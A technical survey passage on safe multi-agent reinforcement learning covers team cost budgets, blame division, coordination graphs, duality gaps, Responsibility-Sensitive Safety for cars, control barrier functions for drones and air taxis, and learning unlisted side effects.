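In the main test, rovers had to gather at points of interest, three or four at a time, without colliding. With either kind of budget, E2C earned about as much reward as a method with no safety limit and roughly halved the cost. The team budget did better than equal shares as the number of rovers grew. In two of three other tasks, in which three agents faced an opponent, the choice of budget made no significant difference. A later summary, *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025), by Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, covers two tasks and reports that the team budget did better in one. These results favour a team budget over equal shares, but unequal shares suited to each robot's task might have done just as well.

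Applying the same penalty per minute to every robot can produce such shares without anyone working them out in advance. If the penalty is 2 per minute for both robots in the aisle, robot 1 stays for 8 minutes and robot 2 for 2, because another minute would then be worth less to either robot than the penalty. The difficulty is getting all agents to use the same penalty when no central computer sets it.

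*Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), by Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, offers a solution for power grids. Each building learns a policy that takes the multiplier as an input. While the system runs, each building keeps its own copy of the multiplier and exchanges it with its neighbours until the copies roughly agree. Without this exchange, each building would adjust its copy only by comparing its own use with an equal share of capacity, and the equal shares would in effect become individual limits.

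In the experiments, buildings without this exchange met the capacity limit only by postponing their demand indefinitely. With it, they kept to the limit and met their demand, at a cost within 0.2 per cent of what a central controller achieved. The method worked with 1,000 agents, whereas Gu and colleagues' experiments in 2021 had at most eight. However, it assumes that no agent's actions affect another agent's state, so it doesn't apply to robots that can collide. It also limits only the long-run average, which suits a grid that can tolerate brief peaks.

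### Dividing the blame

Even with a single team budget, each robot has to learn which of its actions caused the harm. Zheng and colleagues describe three robots pushing a large package towards a goal. The package hits an obstacle, and one robot should have pushed sideways, while the other two were right to push forward. If the learning program penalizes all three equally, it also discourages the useful pushing, and the robots deadlock.

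SafeDiSTL divides the blame according to influence. The designer writes the rule in a form of temporal logic that measures how far a run is from breaking the rule, or how badly it breaks it. For the package, the measure is the smallest clearance from any obstacle during the whole episode. The program then works in four steps:

1. It records when the violation gets worse than ever before. If the package is too close by 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 millimetres at five successive steps, the costs are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1. They add up to 6, the worst violation.
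2. It works backwards through the simulator to find how much a small change in each robot's push at each step would have changed the worst clearance.
3. It divides each step's cost in proportion to these sensitivities. If they are in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1 when a cost of 3 arises, the robots' shares are 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3.
4. Each robot learns from its own share, but the program adjusts the multiplier according to the team's total.

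This cost does not depend on how long a violation lasts. A package that stays 6 millimetres too close for the whole episode adds no more to the team's cost than one that comes that close for an instant. The sensitivities also do not reflect direction, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A robot's share depends on how much a different push would have mattered, not on whether its actual push helped or hurt.

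The experiments covered package transport and a task in which four agents had to pass through gaps between obstacles without losing radio contact. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal, followed the rule, or did both. "Equal blame" is SafeDiSTL with the cost divided equally.

| Method | Transport: goal | Transport: rule kept | Transport: both | Radio contact: goal | Radio contact: rule kept | Radio contact: both |
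|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, no safety cost | 76 | 10 | 9 | 51 | 1 | 1 |
| MACPO | 0 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 31 | 4 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 34 | 33 | 7 | 53 | 57 | 33 |
| Equal blame | <1 | 74 | <1 | 54 | 3 | 3 |
| SafeDiSTL | 42 | 82 | 36 | 72 | 55 | 44 |

The transport figures are for one obstacle. They support the argument about deadlock, since robots trained with equal blame kept the package clear in most runs but almost never got it to the goal. With a different way of adjusting the multiplier, they did both in about 6 per cent of runs, still far below 36 per cent. When there were three obstacles, SafeDiSTL did both in only 3.5 per cent of runs and kept to the rule slightly less often than MAPPO-Lagrangian.

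The results differ in a third task, where six outer districts of a city send traffic through a shared centre that becomes congested above about 8,800 vehicles. SafeDiSTL completed 71 per cent as many trips as a method that ignored the limit, compared with 48 per cent for MACPO and 43 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and all three kept the centre almost free of overload. But equal blame completed 79 per cent, with almost as little overload. SafeDiSTL's advantage over the older methods here seems to come from how it measures the cost, not how it divides the blame. One likely reason is that the six districts have similar roles, so equal blame is roughly correct.

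### Treating the team as pairs

Another approach breaks the team's cost into costs for pairs of robots. In CG-CMARL, a coordination-graph method by Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, the same neural network handles every pair. For each combination of the pair's actions, it separately predicts future reward and future collisions. If each robot has five actions, ten robots have almost 9.8 million joint actions, but they form only 45 pairs with 25 combinations each.

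Each robot belongs to several pairs, so the robots have to reconcile their choices by exchanging messages. For each action it could take, a robot receives the best score that each of its pairs could reach. After several rounds, it picks the action with the highest total. The score is predicted reward minus λ times predicted collisions. Because the network predicts reward and collisions separately, an operator can change λ after training to make the same team more or less cautious.

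In the tests, three to ten robots had to cover a set of landmarks without touching. With three robots and values of λ between 0.05 and 1, the team covered 70 to 82 per cent of the landmarks at a safety level of 93 to 99 per cent. No other method in the comparison reached this combination. With λ near zero, several robots headed for the same landmark, so the team covered fewer landmarks and collided more. With λ at 5 and above, the robots dodged so erratically that they sometimes caused new collisions.

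Amaya-Corredor and colleagues set the training limit at zero collisions, but the robots still collided. The larger teams had an easier task in one respect, because they used smaller robots. A cost on pairs also can't express every joint prohibition. If a bridge easily carries two robots but three overload it, a cost on pairs that penalizes three robots for being on the bridge together also penalizes two.

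### Low costs from robots that barely move

A low cost is a good result only if the robots are also doing their task. Shmueli and Shperberg show this with simulated walking robots whose joints are divided among several agents. The team incurs a cost whenever the robot exceeds a speed limit, and the budget is 25 per episode. After a million training steps, the robots trained with MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian had costs close to zero because they had not yet learned to move.

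| Robot and method | Reward, 1 million steps | Cost, 1 million steps | Reward, 10 million steps | Cost, 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, MACPO | 268 | 0.2 | 798 | 10.5 |
| Ant, MAPPO-Lagrangian | 439 | 0.1 | 1,580 | 1.4 |
| Ant, CA-MAMBA | 1,836 | 17.4 | – | – |
| HalfCheetah, MACPO | 207 | 0.0 | 1,374 | 22.0 |
| HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian | 791 | 0.2 | 1,141 | 0.0 |
| HalfCheetah, CA-MAMBA | 2,527 | 16.6 | – | – |

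Two agents control each robot in the table. MACPO's robots had a low cost before they learned to walk, and their cost rose towards the cost limit as they learned. After 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian's ant also had a low cost, but it was moving well and rarely broke the speed limit. A low cost alone therefore doesn't show whether a robot is moving well within the speed limit or hasn't yet learned to walk.

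CA-MAMBA, Shmueli and Shperberg's method, learns faster because the agents build a simulator from their experience and do most of their training inside it. But the simulator can underestimate harm. It did so in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in the cases that Shmueli and Shperberg describe in detail. They therefore adjust the multiplier using costs measured in real episodes.

They also tested the method in the video game StarCraft, with a limit of zero casualties. The cost of a battle is the number of soldiers lost, plus the number of survivors if enemies remain at the end. With eight soldiers on each side, a team that ignored the cost had an average cost of 5.28 and won 63 per cent of its battles. With an adjustable multiplier, the cost fell to 2.05 and the win rate rose to 95 per cent. With the multiplier fixed at 5, the agents learned to avoid combat and won no battles. The cost was then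 8, the maximum, because survivors count when enemies remain. If the cost had covered only casualties, avoiding combat would have given a cost of zero and met the limit.

Task reward alone is also a poor check on safety. Zhu and colleagues found that disturbing a few agents' sensors can raise a team's safety cost while its task reward stays normal. They recommend monitoring predicted and observed safety costs alongside performance.

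### When no price leads to the best safe policy

Methods based on a multiplier rely on the assumption that, with the right multiplier, the policy with the highest score is also the best policy within the limit. According to Shmueli and Shperberg, who cite a 2024 paper by Ziyi Chen, Yi Zhou and Heng Huang, this assumption can fail when cooperating agents choose their actions separately. The resulting shortfall is called a duality gap.

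For example, suppose two robots can lift a crate only by working together. At each step, each robot either enters a loading bay or stays out, and the team earns 1 if both enter. If either enters, the team incurs a cost of 1 because nobody else can use the bay. The robots may block the bay at most half the time on average. With a signal that both can see, they could enter together half the time and earn 0.5 per step. Without a signal or a clock, each has to decide independently at random. They then earn the most within the limit if each enters with probability 0.293, which yields 0.293², or about 0.086 per step.

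No multiplier λ leads the robots to this policy. Always entering scores best when λ is below 1, even though it blocks the bay all the time, and never entering scores best when λ is above 1. When λ is 1, both policies score 0, while the best safe policy scores 0.086 − 0.5 = −0.414. A learning program may therefore raise and lower λ indefinitely, with the robots switching between always entering and never entering. Their average over training may meet the limit, even though neither policy is both useful and within the limit.

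The convergence proof for CG-CMARL assumes that no such gap exists whenever some policy stays strictly within the limit. The crate example satisfies the proof's conditions but has a gap, so the assumption does not hold in general. Messages between the robots may reduce the problem in practice. The power-grid method avoids the problem because each agent's reward and consumption depend only on its own state and actions.

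Some researchers instead aim for a Nash equilibrium within the limit, and have proved that certain methods reach one in constrained Markov potential games. In these games, a single function tracks how each agent's reward changes when that agent changes its policy. Teams with a shared reward are the simplest case. But Dai and colleagues object that these methods require every agent to know the state of the whole system, which is impractical in large networks.

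An equilibrium can also be a poor result for the team. Suppose the team earns 1 for each robot that goes through the doorway, and the robots may collide in at most a quarter of encounters. If each robot goes half the time, neither can go more often without breaking the limit. This is an equilibrium, and the team earns 1 on average. If one robot always goes and the other goes a quarter of the time, the collision rate is the same and this is also an equilibrium, but the team earns 1.25 on average.

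A team that has long met the limit can also exceed it as it keeps learning. CA-MAMBA's ant had a cost of zero after 100,000 steps. As it learned to run faster, its average cost rose to 83 after 800,000 steps, more than three times the limit, before falling to 17.4 at the end. While a team is below its budget, the multiplier falls or stays at zero, so nothing holds the team back until it has exceeded the limit. Even a rising multiplier does not help if the program's cost estimates miss the unsafe action altogether. Shmueli and Shperberg construct a case in which the multiplier grows without bound and the policy stays unsafe.

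### Ranking norms above the task

A budget treats harm below the limit as acceptable. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Simon Rosen, 2026) instead proposes ranking a team's norms by importance, with task reward last. For example, a team of rescue robots would choose among policies first by how well they avoid harming people, then by how little other damage they cause, and last by how many fires they put out. Rosen and colleagues have published a benchmark for single agents with ranked norms, on which standard learning methods perform poorly, but the version for teams is still only planned.

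Rosen intends to enforce the ranking with weights large enough that no gain in task reward can outweigh breaking a norm. If task reward ranges from 0 to 100 and policies differ by at least one whole violation, any weight above 100 per violation is enough. But if two policies differ only by a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the weight has to exceed 100 million. A team that strictly followed the ranking would give up all its task reward to remove that chance, and in many settings the surest way to remove it is for the robots to stay still.

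## Vehicles kept apart by pairwise rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) turns the joint prohibition "no collisions" into duties for each driver. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at Mobileye, a driving technology company. The aim is cars that never cause a crash, whereas a cost budget for road traffic would have to state how many crashes are acceptable.

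RSS does not guarantee that a car is never in a crash. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop a neighbouring car from driving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also reject test mileage as proof of safety. Showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and every change to the planning software would require starting the test again.

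### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another. In the worst case that RSS considers, the front car brakes hard just as the rear car is speeding up, and the rear car reacts late and brakes less sharply. To avoid a collision even then, the rear car must keep a gap of at least

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / (2bₘᵢₙ) − v₂² / (2bₘₐₓ).

Here v₁ is the rear car's speed, v₂ is the front car's speed and ρ is the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most *a* during that time and then brakes by at least bₘᵢₙ. The front car brakes by at most bₘₐₓ. If the formula gives a negative number, the required gap is zero.

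For example, suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 1 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it brakes and reaches 22 m/s, so it needs another 22²/8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres, so the safe gap is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

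Much of this gap comes from the difference between the two braking figures. If the rear car could also guarantee 8 m/s², 26.25 metres would be enough. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed could then carry about 2,300 cars an hour instead of 1,170. If the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the gap would be 81.5 metres and the lane could carry about 830 cars an hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

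### Why the duties prevent collisions

When the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² during the response time. It must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again, and if it has stopped, it must not start. The front car must not brake harder than 8 m/s². The proof is by induction. Each dangerous period starts from a safe gap, and the required response ends it without a collision, so the next period also starts from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, to confirm the argument for movement along a lane.

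This argument holds only if all cars comply, detect each other correctly and have brakes that work as well as the formula requires. It also fails if the front car slows faster than expected, for example because it hits a wall. In the worst case, a rear car that had kept the full 56.5 metres would then crash into it at about 14 m/s.

Each car calculates a separate limit on its acceleration for every other car and obeys the lowest. If the limits are +1, 0 and −4 m/s², it brakes at 4 m/s². This works because braking at that rate satisfies all the limits at once, and the cars behind must already allow for braking of up to 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a small change to the cars' duties could make them conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another approached fast from behind, it might have to brake and accelerate at the same moment.

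### Who is to blame

Under RSS, if two cars collide, at least one of them failed to respond as required and is responsible for the crash. The required response depends on how the danger arose. Two cars are in danger only when they are too close both along the road and across it. If the gap along the road was the last to become unsafe, the rear car had to brake. If the sideways gap was the last, any car moving sideways towards the other had to stop doing so. A driver who cuts in too closely can therefore be responsible for a crash even if the other car hits theirs from behind.

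Under RSS, a car is not automatically to blame for a crash it could have prevented. It is not responsible, for example, if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. But a car must compensate for another driver's mistake if it can do so without causing another accident. For example, a car with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the junction if it has room to do so.

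In the doorway example, splitting the prohibition meant favouring one robot arbitrarily. RSS instead relies on conventions that drivers already know. The car behind yields to the car in front, and a car on a side road yields to cars on the main road.

Standard 2846, an industry standard from the engineering association IEEE (2022), now covers some of the assumptions that such models need. It gives developers a minimum set of assumptions about other road users to consider. IEEE's working group states that the standard excludes errors in perception and prediction and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. In May 2026, IEEE reported that an approved draft amendment covering more scenarios and road users was on sale, with formal publication planned for the summer. The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. Regulators occasionally attend as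 observers, a smaller role than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind for them.

### Control barrier functions

RSS requires a response only once the gap is too small. A control barrier function restricts vehicles earlier and more gradually. It is a function *B* of the vehicles' positions and speeds that is positive when they are safely apart and zero at the edge of the safe set. The vehicles must choose controls that satisfy

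dB/dt + γB ≥ 0,

where γ is a positive constant. *B* may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero as *B* does, so *B* never becomes negative.

Suppose two robots drive towards each other, can change speed instantly and must stay at least 2 metres apart. Let *B* be the gap minus 2, and let γ be 0.5 per second. At a gap of 10 metres, *B* is 8, so the robots may approach each other at a combined speed of up to 4 m/s. At 4 metres the limit is 1 m/s, and at 2 metres it is zero.

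The robots still have to divide the permitted speed between them. Suppose that at 10 metres robot 1 plans to drive at 5 m/s and robot 2 at 1 m/s. If each may use half the limit, they drive at 2 and 1 m/s, and 1 m/s of the 4 m/s limit goes unused. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) instead has both vehicles compute the permitted pair of actions with the smallest total squared change from their planned actions, and each vehicle carries out its own part. In this example, the robots drive at 4 and 0 m/s. This uses the whole limit, but it stops robot 2, and each robot has to know the other's planned action. If one vehicle may not cooperate, the other can plan for its worst possible action, but this requires more distance.

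A barrier based on the gap alone fails for vehicles with momentum, because they may be moving too fast to stop in time. Choi and colleagues therefore calculate how close two vehicles would come if both did their best to stay apart. *B* is this distance minus the required separation, so it is negative exactly when the pair can no longer avoid coming too close. For two air taxis, they ran the calculation before any flight, and it took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

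### Safe in every pair but not as a group

Suppose three drones that can't stop or turn back are about to reach a wall at the same moment. The wall has two windows, each wide enough for only one drone. Any two of the drones could take different windows, so every pair is safe on its own. But with all three, either two must use the same window or one must hit the wall.

The rule that no two vehicles may come too close can be checked one pair at a time. But a designer also has to exclude every state from which a violation is unavoidable, and checking each pair separately does not find all of these states. Researchers call the states that are safe for every pair but not for the whole group "leaky corners".

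Choi and colleagues show that this can happen in open airspace. In their example, an air taxi flying at 110 knots meets two others, each between 1.3 and 1.5 kilometres away. Each pair is inside its safe set, and the barrier keeps the first air taxi apart from either of the others alone. With all three present, the separation falls below the minimum even though they all try to avoid each other. Cars under RSS can satisfy all their duties by braking, but these air taxis must fly at 60 knots or more to stay in the air, and they turn and slow down only gradually.

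Calculating the exact safe set for three aircraft would remove the leaky corners, but the standard method works through a grid of possible situations. Describing a pair of air taxis takes five numbers: two for relative position, one for relative heading and two for speed. A third aircraft adds four more. If each number can take 50 values, the grid grows from about 310 million points to almost 2 quadrillion. If computing time grew in proportion, a one-hour calculation would take about 700 years. Neural networks can approximate larger safe sets, but certifying that the result is safe remains an open problem.

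According to Choi and colleagues, the collision-avoidance systems on airliners assume that each conflict involves no more than two aircraft, and earlier traffic planning normally ensures this. Planning might not be able to ensure it in dense air-taxi traffic.

### Training vehicles to avoid three-way conflicts

Choi and colleagues therefore train vehicles to stay out of situations where a leaky corner could arise. They calculate a conflict radius, beyond which a vehicle can avoid another even if the other behaves as badly as possible. The radius is 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart, and 1 metre for small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart. If at most one other vehicle is within this radius, the two can cooperate to avoid each other while the rest keep away.

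This reasoning protects one vehicle at a time. The others may get in each other's way while avoiding it, so Choi and colleagues claim a guarantee only for pairs.

The method has three layers. A learned policy chooses an action, a second component finds the neighbour with the lowest *B*, and a safety filter changes the action if it would break the barrier condition with that neighbour. The vehicles train without the filter for the first half of training. The filter is then turned on with a required separation of zero, which grows to its full value so that the vehicles do not become too cautious to explore. A vehicle also receives a penalty when more than one other vehicle is inside its conflict radius and at least one of them is approaching. This penalizes situations that could become unsafe before any violation occurs.

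Choi and colleagues tested the method on simulated air taxis over the San Francisco Bay Area. In one scenario, eight aircraft merged into a single corridor. In the other, 16 flew along two crossing corridors. Aircraft had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, so a violation did not necessarily mean a near-collision.

| Training | Merge: mean travel time | Merge: too close | Merge: several within radius | Crossing: mean travel time | Crossing: too close | Crossing: several within radius |
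|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 2.4% | 987 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Filter only | 618 s | 0.042% | 5.5% | 781 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Filter and penalty | 451 s | 0.021% | 3.2% | 661 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method cut travel times by a third compared with training that ignored safety, but at the crossing it was hardly any safer. No method eliminated violations. In the merge, the vehicles trained without any safety measures least often had several neighbours within the radius, yet they had the most violations, so avoiding such encounters can't be the only thing that matters for safety.

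The method did better with simulated drones, which can stop. When eight drones had to cross between two lines in random order, they never came too close to each other. Two other methods had violation rates of about 9 per cent, although both had done well with four drones. In a test where three real drones had to pass through two shared waypoints, the full method took 12.95 seconds. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint that others were using and it had to come round again.

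### Learning to have no violations at all

*Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) presents Def-MARL, a method that needs no barrier function worked out in advance. Unlike average-cost training, it aims for no violations at any step. An adjustable multiplier works poorly for this goal because the team's violations can never fall below a limit of zero. The multiplier can therefore only rise, and learning becomes unstable as it grows.

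Def-MARL instead uses a ceiling *z* on the cost of the task, such as the time or distance it takes. Let J be a policy's task cost and h its worst safety violation, where h is zero or less if the policy is safe. For each *z*, the program looks for the policy that minimizes

max(h, J − z).

The best policy is the one that brings this value to zero or below at the smallest *z*. Suppose policy A costs 5 but has h = 1, policy B costs 8 with h = −0.2, and policy C costs 12 with h = −1. At z = 5, the values are 1, 3 and 7, so no policy qualifies. At z = 8, policy B reaches 0, so it is the best choice. Raising the cost ceiling *z* never makes policy A qualify, because its violation *h* does not depend on *z*.

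In training, one program learns how the whole team behaves under many different ceilings. Each vehicle then finds the lowest ceiling at which it predicts no violation of its own. In theory, connected vehicles should share these numbers and all use the highest, so that the ceiling is high enough for the vehicle that most needs caution. Leaving out this exchange made little difference in practice.

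Zhang and colleagues trained a team of eight simulated agents and then tested the policy on 512 agents at the same density. On average, 99.5 per cent of the agents stayed safe throughout. That leaves two or three unsafe agents in a typical run, which would violate a prohibition on any agent in the group becoming unsafe.

The researchers also flew three real drones through a narrow corridor from 16 starting positions. Def-MARL's drones went through one by one and succeeded every time. A central planner with the same objective never succeeded, because it sent only the drone nearest the goals and left the others behind. With a goal assigned to each drone, the central planner succeeded in 87.5 per cent of runs. Drones that planned separately, also with assigned goals, succeeded in 62.5 per cent and sometimes came too close to each other.

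In Def-MARL, each vehicle's estimate of future violations comes from runs with the whole team, so it can reflect conflicts among three or more vehicles, not just between pairs. The estimate's accuracy depends on the training. Zhang and colleagues note that the safety guarantee requires an exact solution, which neural networks don't provide, and that their model leaves out disturbances and communication delays.

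### A proof from local constraints

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a safety proof for any number of vehicles, each acting only on constraints that involve its own neighbours. A learned planner gives each vehicle a nearby point to aim for, and a fixed controller adjusts the vehicle's movement to keep it safe.

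The controller works as follows:

1. For each neighbour, it calculates a number *h* that is zero or less when the two are far enough apart, including a margin for braking.
2. It adds a slack variable μ, equal to the remaining safety margin, so that h + μ = 0. The combinations of states and margins that satisfy this equation form the "constraint manifold".
3. It removes any part of the intended movement that would break the equation. The margin can change only slowly when it is small, so it never falls below zero.
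4. It treats the neighbours' movements as a drift that it observes and cancels.

If every vehicle satisfies its own constraints, every pair is safe. The whole group is then safe too, because the prohibition applies only to pairs. The proof assumes that each vehicle can always satisfy all its constraints at once, which may not be true.

The routine assumptions are that the constraints are smooth, at least one safe state exists, the possible states stay within bounds, and all vehicles start out safe. Each vehicle must also control only its own movement and observe its neighbours' positions and velocities. These observations may not be quite enough, because the braking margin depends on closing speed, so cancelling the drift exactly also requires the neighbour's current acceleration.

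The proof also assumes two conditions that rule out conflicts among three vehicles. First, the constraints at their limit must restrict the vehicle's controls in independent ways. A vehicle moving in a plane has only two independent directions of control, so at most two constraints can be at their limit at once. Even two can be too many if the vehicle is directly between two neighbours, because moving away from one means moving towards the other. Second, some control within the vehicle's physical limits must satisfy all the constraints. A vehicle in a leaky corner eventually has no such control. The proof therefore shows that vehicles are safe if they never enter a leaky corner, but not that they stay out of them.

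Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the controller can only approximate the right correction when too many constraints are at their limit. They say this contributed to the violations in their tests, as did finite time steps, estimation errors and each vehicle considering only its nearest neighbours. The violations affected fewer than 2 per cent of vehicles, and safety stayed close to 100 per cent in tests with up to 21 vehicles after training with three. The situations that the proof leaves out therefore seem to have been uncommon in these tasks.

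### Safe but stuck

Vehicles that can stop can obey a rule against collisions by never moving, much like the shielded robots that mostly stood still. For four of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the table shows the percentage of vehicles that stayed safe and the percentage that also reached their goals, first with the safety controller alone and then with the learned planner added.

| Task | Controller only: safe | Controller only: safe and arrived | With planner: safe | With planner: safe and arrived |
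|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover a set of goals | 97.6 | 49.2 | 99.8 | 87.3 |
| Reach assigned goals | 98.8 | 71.0 | 99.7 | 71.9 |
| Assigned goals, bicycle-like steering | 97.2 | 54.7 | 98.6 | 64.7 |
| Drones in three dimensions | 99.6 | 42.9 | 99.8 | 93.7 |

With the controller alone, up to 57 per cent of the vehicles stayed safe but did not arrive, because they got stuck or took poor routes. Among vehicles with bicycle-like steering, 59 per cent arrived safely without any protection, and fewer did with the controller. The planner helped greatly in two of these four tasks, but in the other two more than a quarter of the vehicles still stayed safe without arriving.

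When Choi and colleagues penalized drones each time the filter had to correct them, the drones had the fewest encounters with several neighbours at once. But they reached an average of 1.26 of their two waypoints, compared with 1.78 under the full method.

RSS can also leave cars stuck, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they want to avoid driving so defensive that it blocks traffic. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a street one lane wide, each with another car stopped close behind it. The two facing cars must brake to a halt and may then only stay put or reverse, but neither has room to reverse. If the cars behind don't move, all four can stay there indefinitely without breaching a duty. Real fleets can also stall, as robotaxis have in San Francisco.

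## Robots whose combined side effects nobody listed

Almost every method so far needs someone to name the harm in advance, whether it is a crash, a jam or a pollution reading above 100. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) studies harms that nobody thought of. In its main example, four robots push boxes, each in its own room, and parts of the floor make noise when a box is pushed over them. The noise from one robot is negligible, but robots in adjacent rooms crossing these parts at the same time are loud. The robots can't collide and none needs another's help, so the designers planned each robot's work separately and left noise out of the model.

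### A penalty on joint actions

Each robot keeps its own task reward, and the team also receives a penalty for side effects:

N(s, a) = Σₗ Nₗ(sₗ, aₗ).

Each *l* is a group of neighbouring robots, and sₗ and aₗ are that group's states and actions. In the tests, a group's penalty is 10 when its members push together on noisy floor and 0 otherwise, so a robot that pushes there while its neighbours are idle gets no penalty.

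The robots don't know this penalty at the start, but the designers must list which groups of robots could cause harm together, even if they have no idea what that harm would be. Choudhury and colleagues also assume that the harm appears immediately and is undesirable rather than catastrophic. These assumptions exclude pollutants that build up slowly and any harm that must not happen even once.

The task ranks above side effects, the reverse of the ranking Rosen proposes for rescue robots. Each robot has a slack, which is the amount of task value it may give up to reduce side effects. With no slack, it can only choose among actions that are equally good for its task.

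### Asking people what is wrong

The robots learn the penalty in a simulator. The program shows a person a joint state and joint action, and the person approves or disapproves. Approved combinations get a penalty of zero, and the others get a fixed positive penalty. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then estimates the penalty for combinations that nobody has judged.

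The number of possible questions grows quickly. On a five-by-five grid, a robot can be in any of 25 places, pushing or not, which makes 50 states. Six robots have 50⁶, or about 15.6 billion, joint states, before counting their actions. Choudhury and colleagues therefore also tried showing people whole runs of the robots at work. This takes fewer questions, but the answers mostly cover situations the robots already get into. Once the robots change their behaviour to avoid noise, they get into situations that nobody has judged.

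In box-pushing tests with five robots, asking enough random questions worked almost as well as perfect feedback, while results from whole runs fluctuated. In a second task, robots painted walls and could block narrow corridors. The penalty was 5 for two or more robots in a corridor and 10 if a person was nearby. With enough questions, both methods halved the side effects.

These experiments assume that people answer without error. In practice, the person must also be able to tell that a simulated scene would be loud, and a simulator whose builders overlooked noise won't play any.

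### Letting neighbours take turns

The robots then learn new policies in four steps. The method uses Q-values, which estimate the total future reward or penalty that follows from an action.

1. Each robot learns Q-values for its own task, as if it were alone.
2. In each state, it keeps only the actions whose Q-values are close enough to the best. If three actions are worth 10, 9.5 and 7 and the permitted loss is 1, it keeps the first two.
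3. One robot in each group learns Q-values for the group's side effects.
4. The robots exchange messages to find the combination of remaining actions with the lowest expected penalty.

One robot can then wait while its neighbour crosses the noisy floor. The robots share their states and their lists of remaining actions, but not the details of their tasks.

Choudhury and colleagues compared this coordination method with two others in which robots learn separately. One divides each group's penalty equally among its members. The other gives each robot a ready-made individual penalty, which would be hard to obtain in practice. With six robots pushing boxes, coordination removed about 60 per cent of the side effects and equal division removed about 50 per cent. In the largest test, with seven robots, coordination removed 90 per cent of them.

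But the robots in that test gave up much more of their task performance. The table shows the average percentage of the permitted loss that they used at the maximum slack.

| Robots | Coordination | Equal division | Individual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 9.5 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 35.9 | 45.7 | 26.4 |

The seven robots also worked on larger grids, so the jump may have little to do with the extra robot. Individual penalties usually reduced performance the least but removed the fewest side effects. Robots given equal shares of the penalty still bore unequal burdens. In a group of four, one robot used 21.6 per cent of its permitted loss and another used 0.5 per cent.

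### Inferring a limit from how others behave

If some agents already respect a prohibition, a newcomer can learn it by watching them. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) say in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* that earlier methods could not recover limits that depend on several agents' states, such as a minimum distance between agents. Their method assumes that the observed agents are at a local Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by slightly changing its own behavior, and searches for limits that would explain why no such change would help.

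The two players who shared a total of 1 in the river section show how this can work. Suppose an observer knows that player 1 wants 1 and player 2 wants ½, but doesn't know the limit. If the players settle at (0.9, 0.1), both get less than they want, which separate limits of 0.9 and 0.1 could explain. If they later settle at (0.6, 0.4), those separate limits no longer fit, because player 2 has exceeded 0.1 and player 1 has stopped short of 0.9. A shared limit of 1 explains both observations.

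Zhang and colleagues prove that, if its assumptions hold, their method never wrongly labels a case safe or unsafe, though it can leave cases undecided. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a related 2022 method by Liu and Zhu in which several learners work together to infer the constraints that an expert respects.

*Inverse Safety Filtering* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets robots learn such limits while they move. A robot that sees an action corrected by another robot's safety filter can infer the limit that caused the correction. The robots need no communication channel, and the researchers tested the method in simulation and on four-legged robots. But none of these methods would discover the noise from the box-pushing robots, because those robots are not yet trying to avoid it.

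### Three tests of responsibility

Once the harm is known, someone has to decide whose behaviour should change. The simplest test is whether the harm would have occurred without a given agent's action. Suppose three robots work around an office, each makes 2 units of noise when it pushes, and noise disturbs the people inside when it reaches 4 units. If two robots push, both are responsible under this test, because one alone would make only 2 units. If all three push, the office is louder, at 6 units, but no robot is responsible, because the other two would still make 4. The test had the same result at the doorway once three or more robots had gone.

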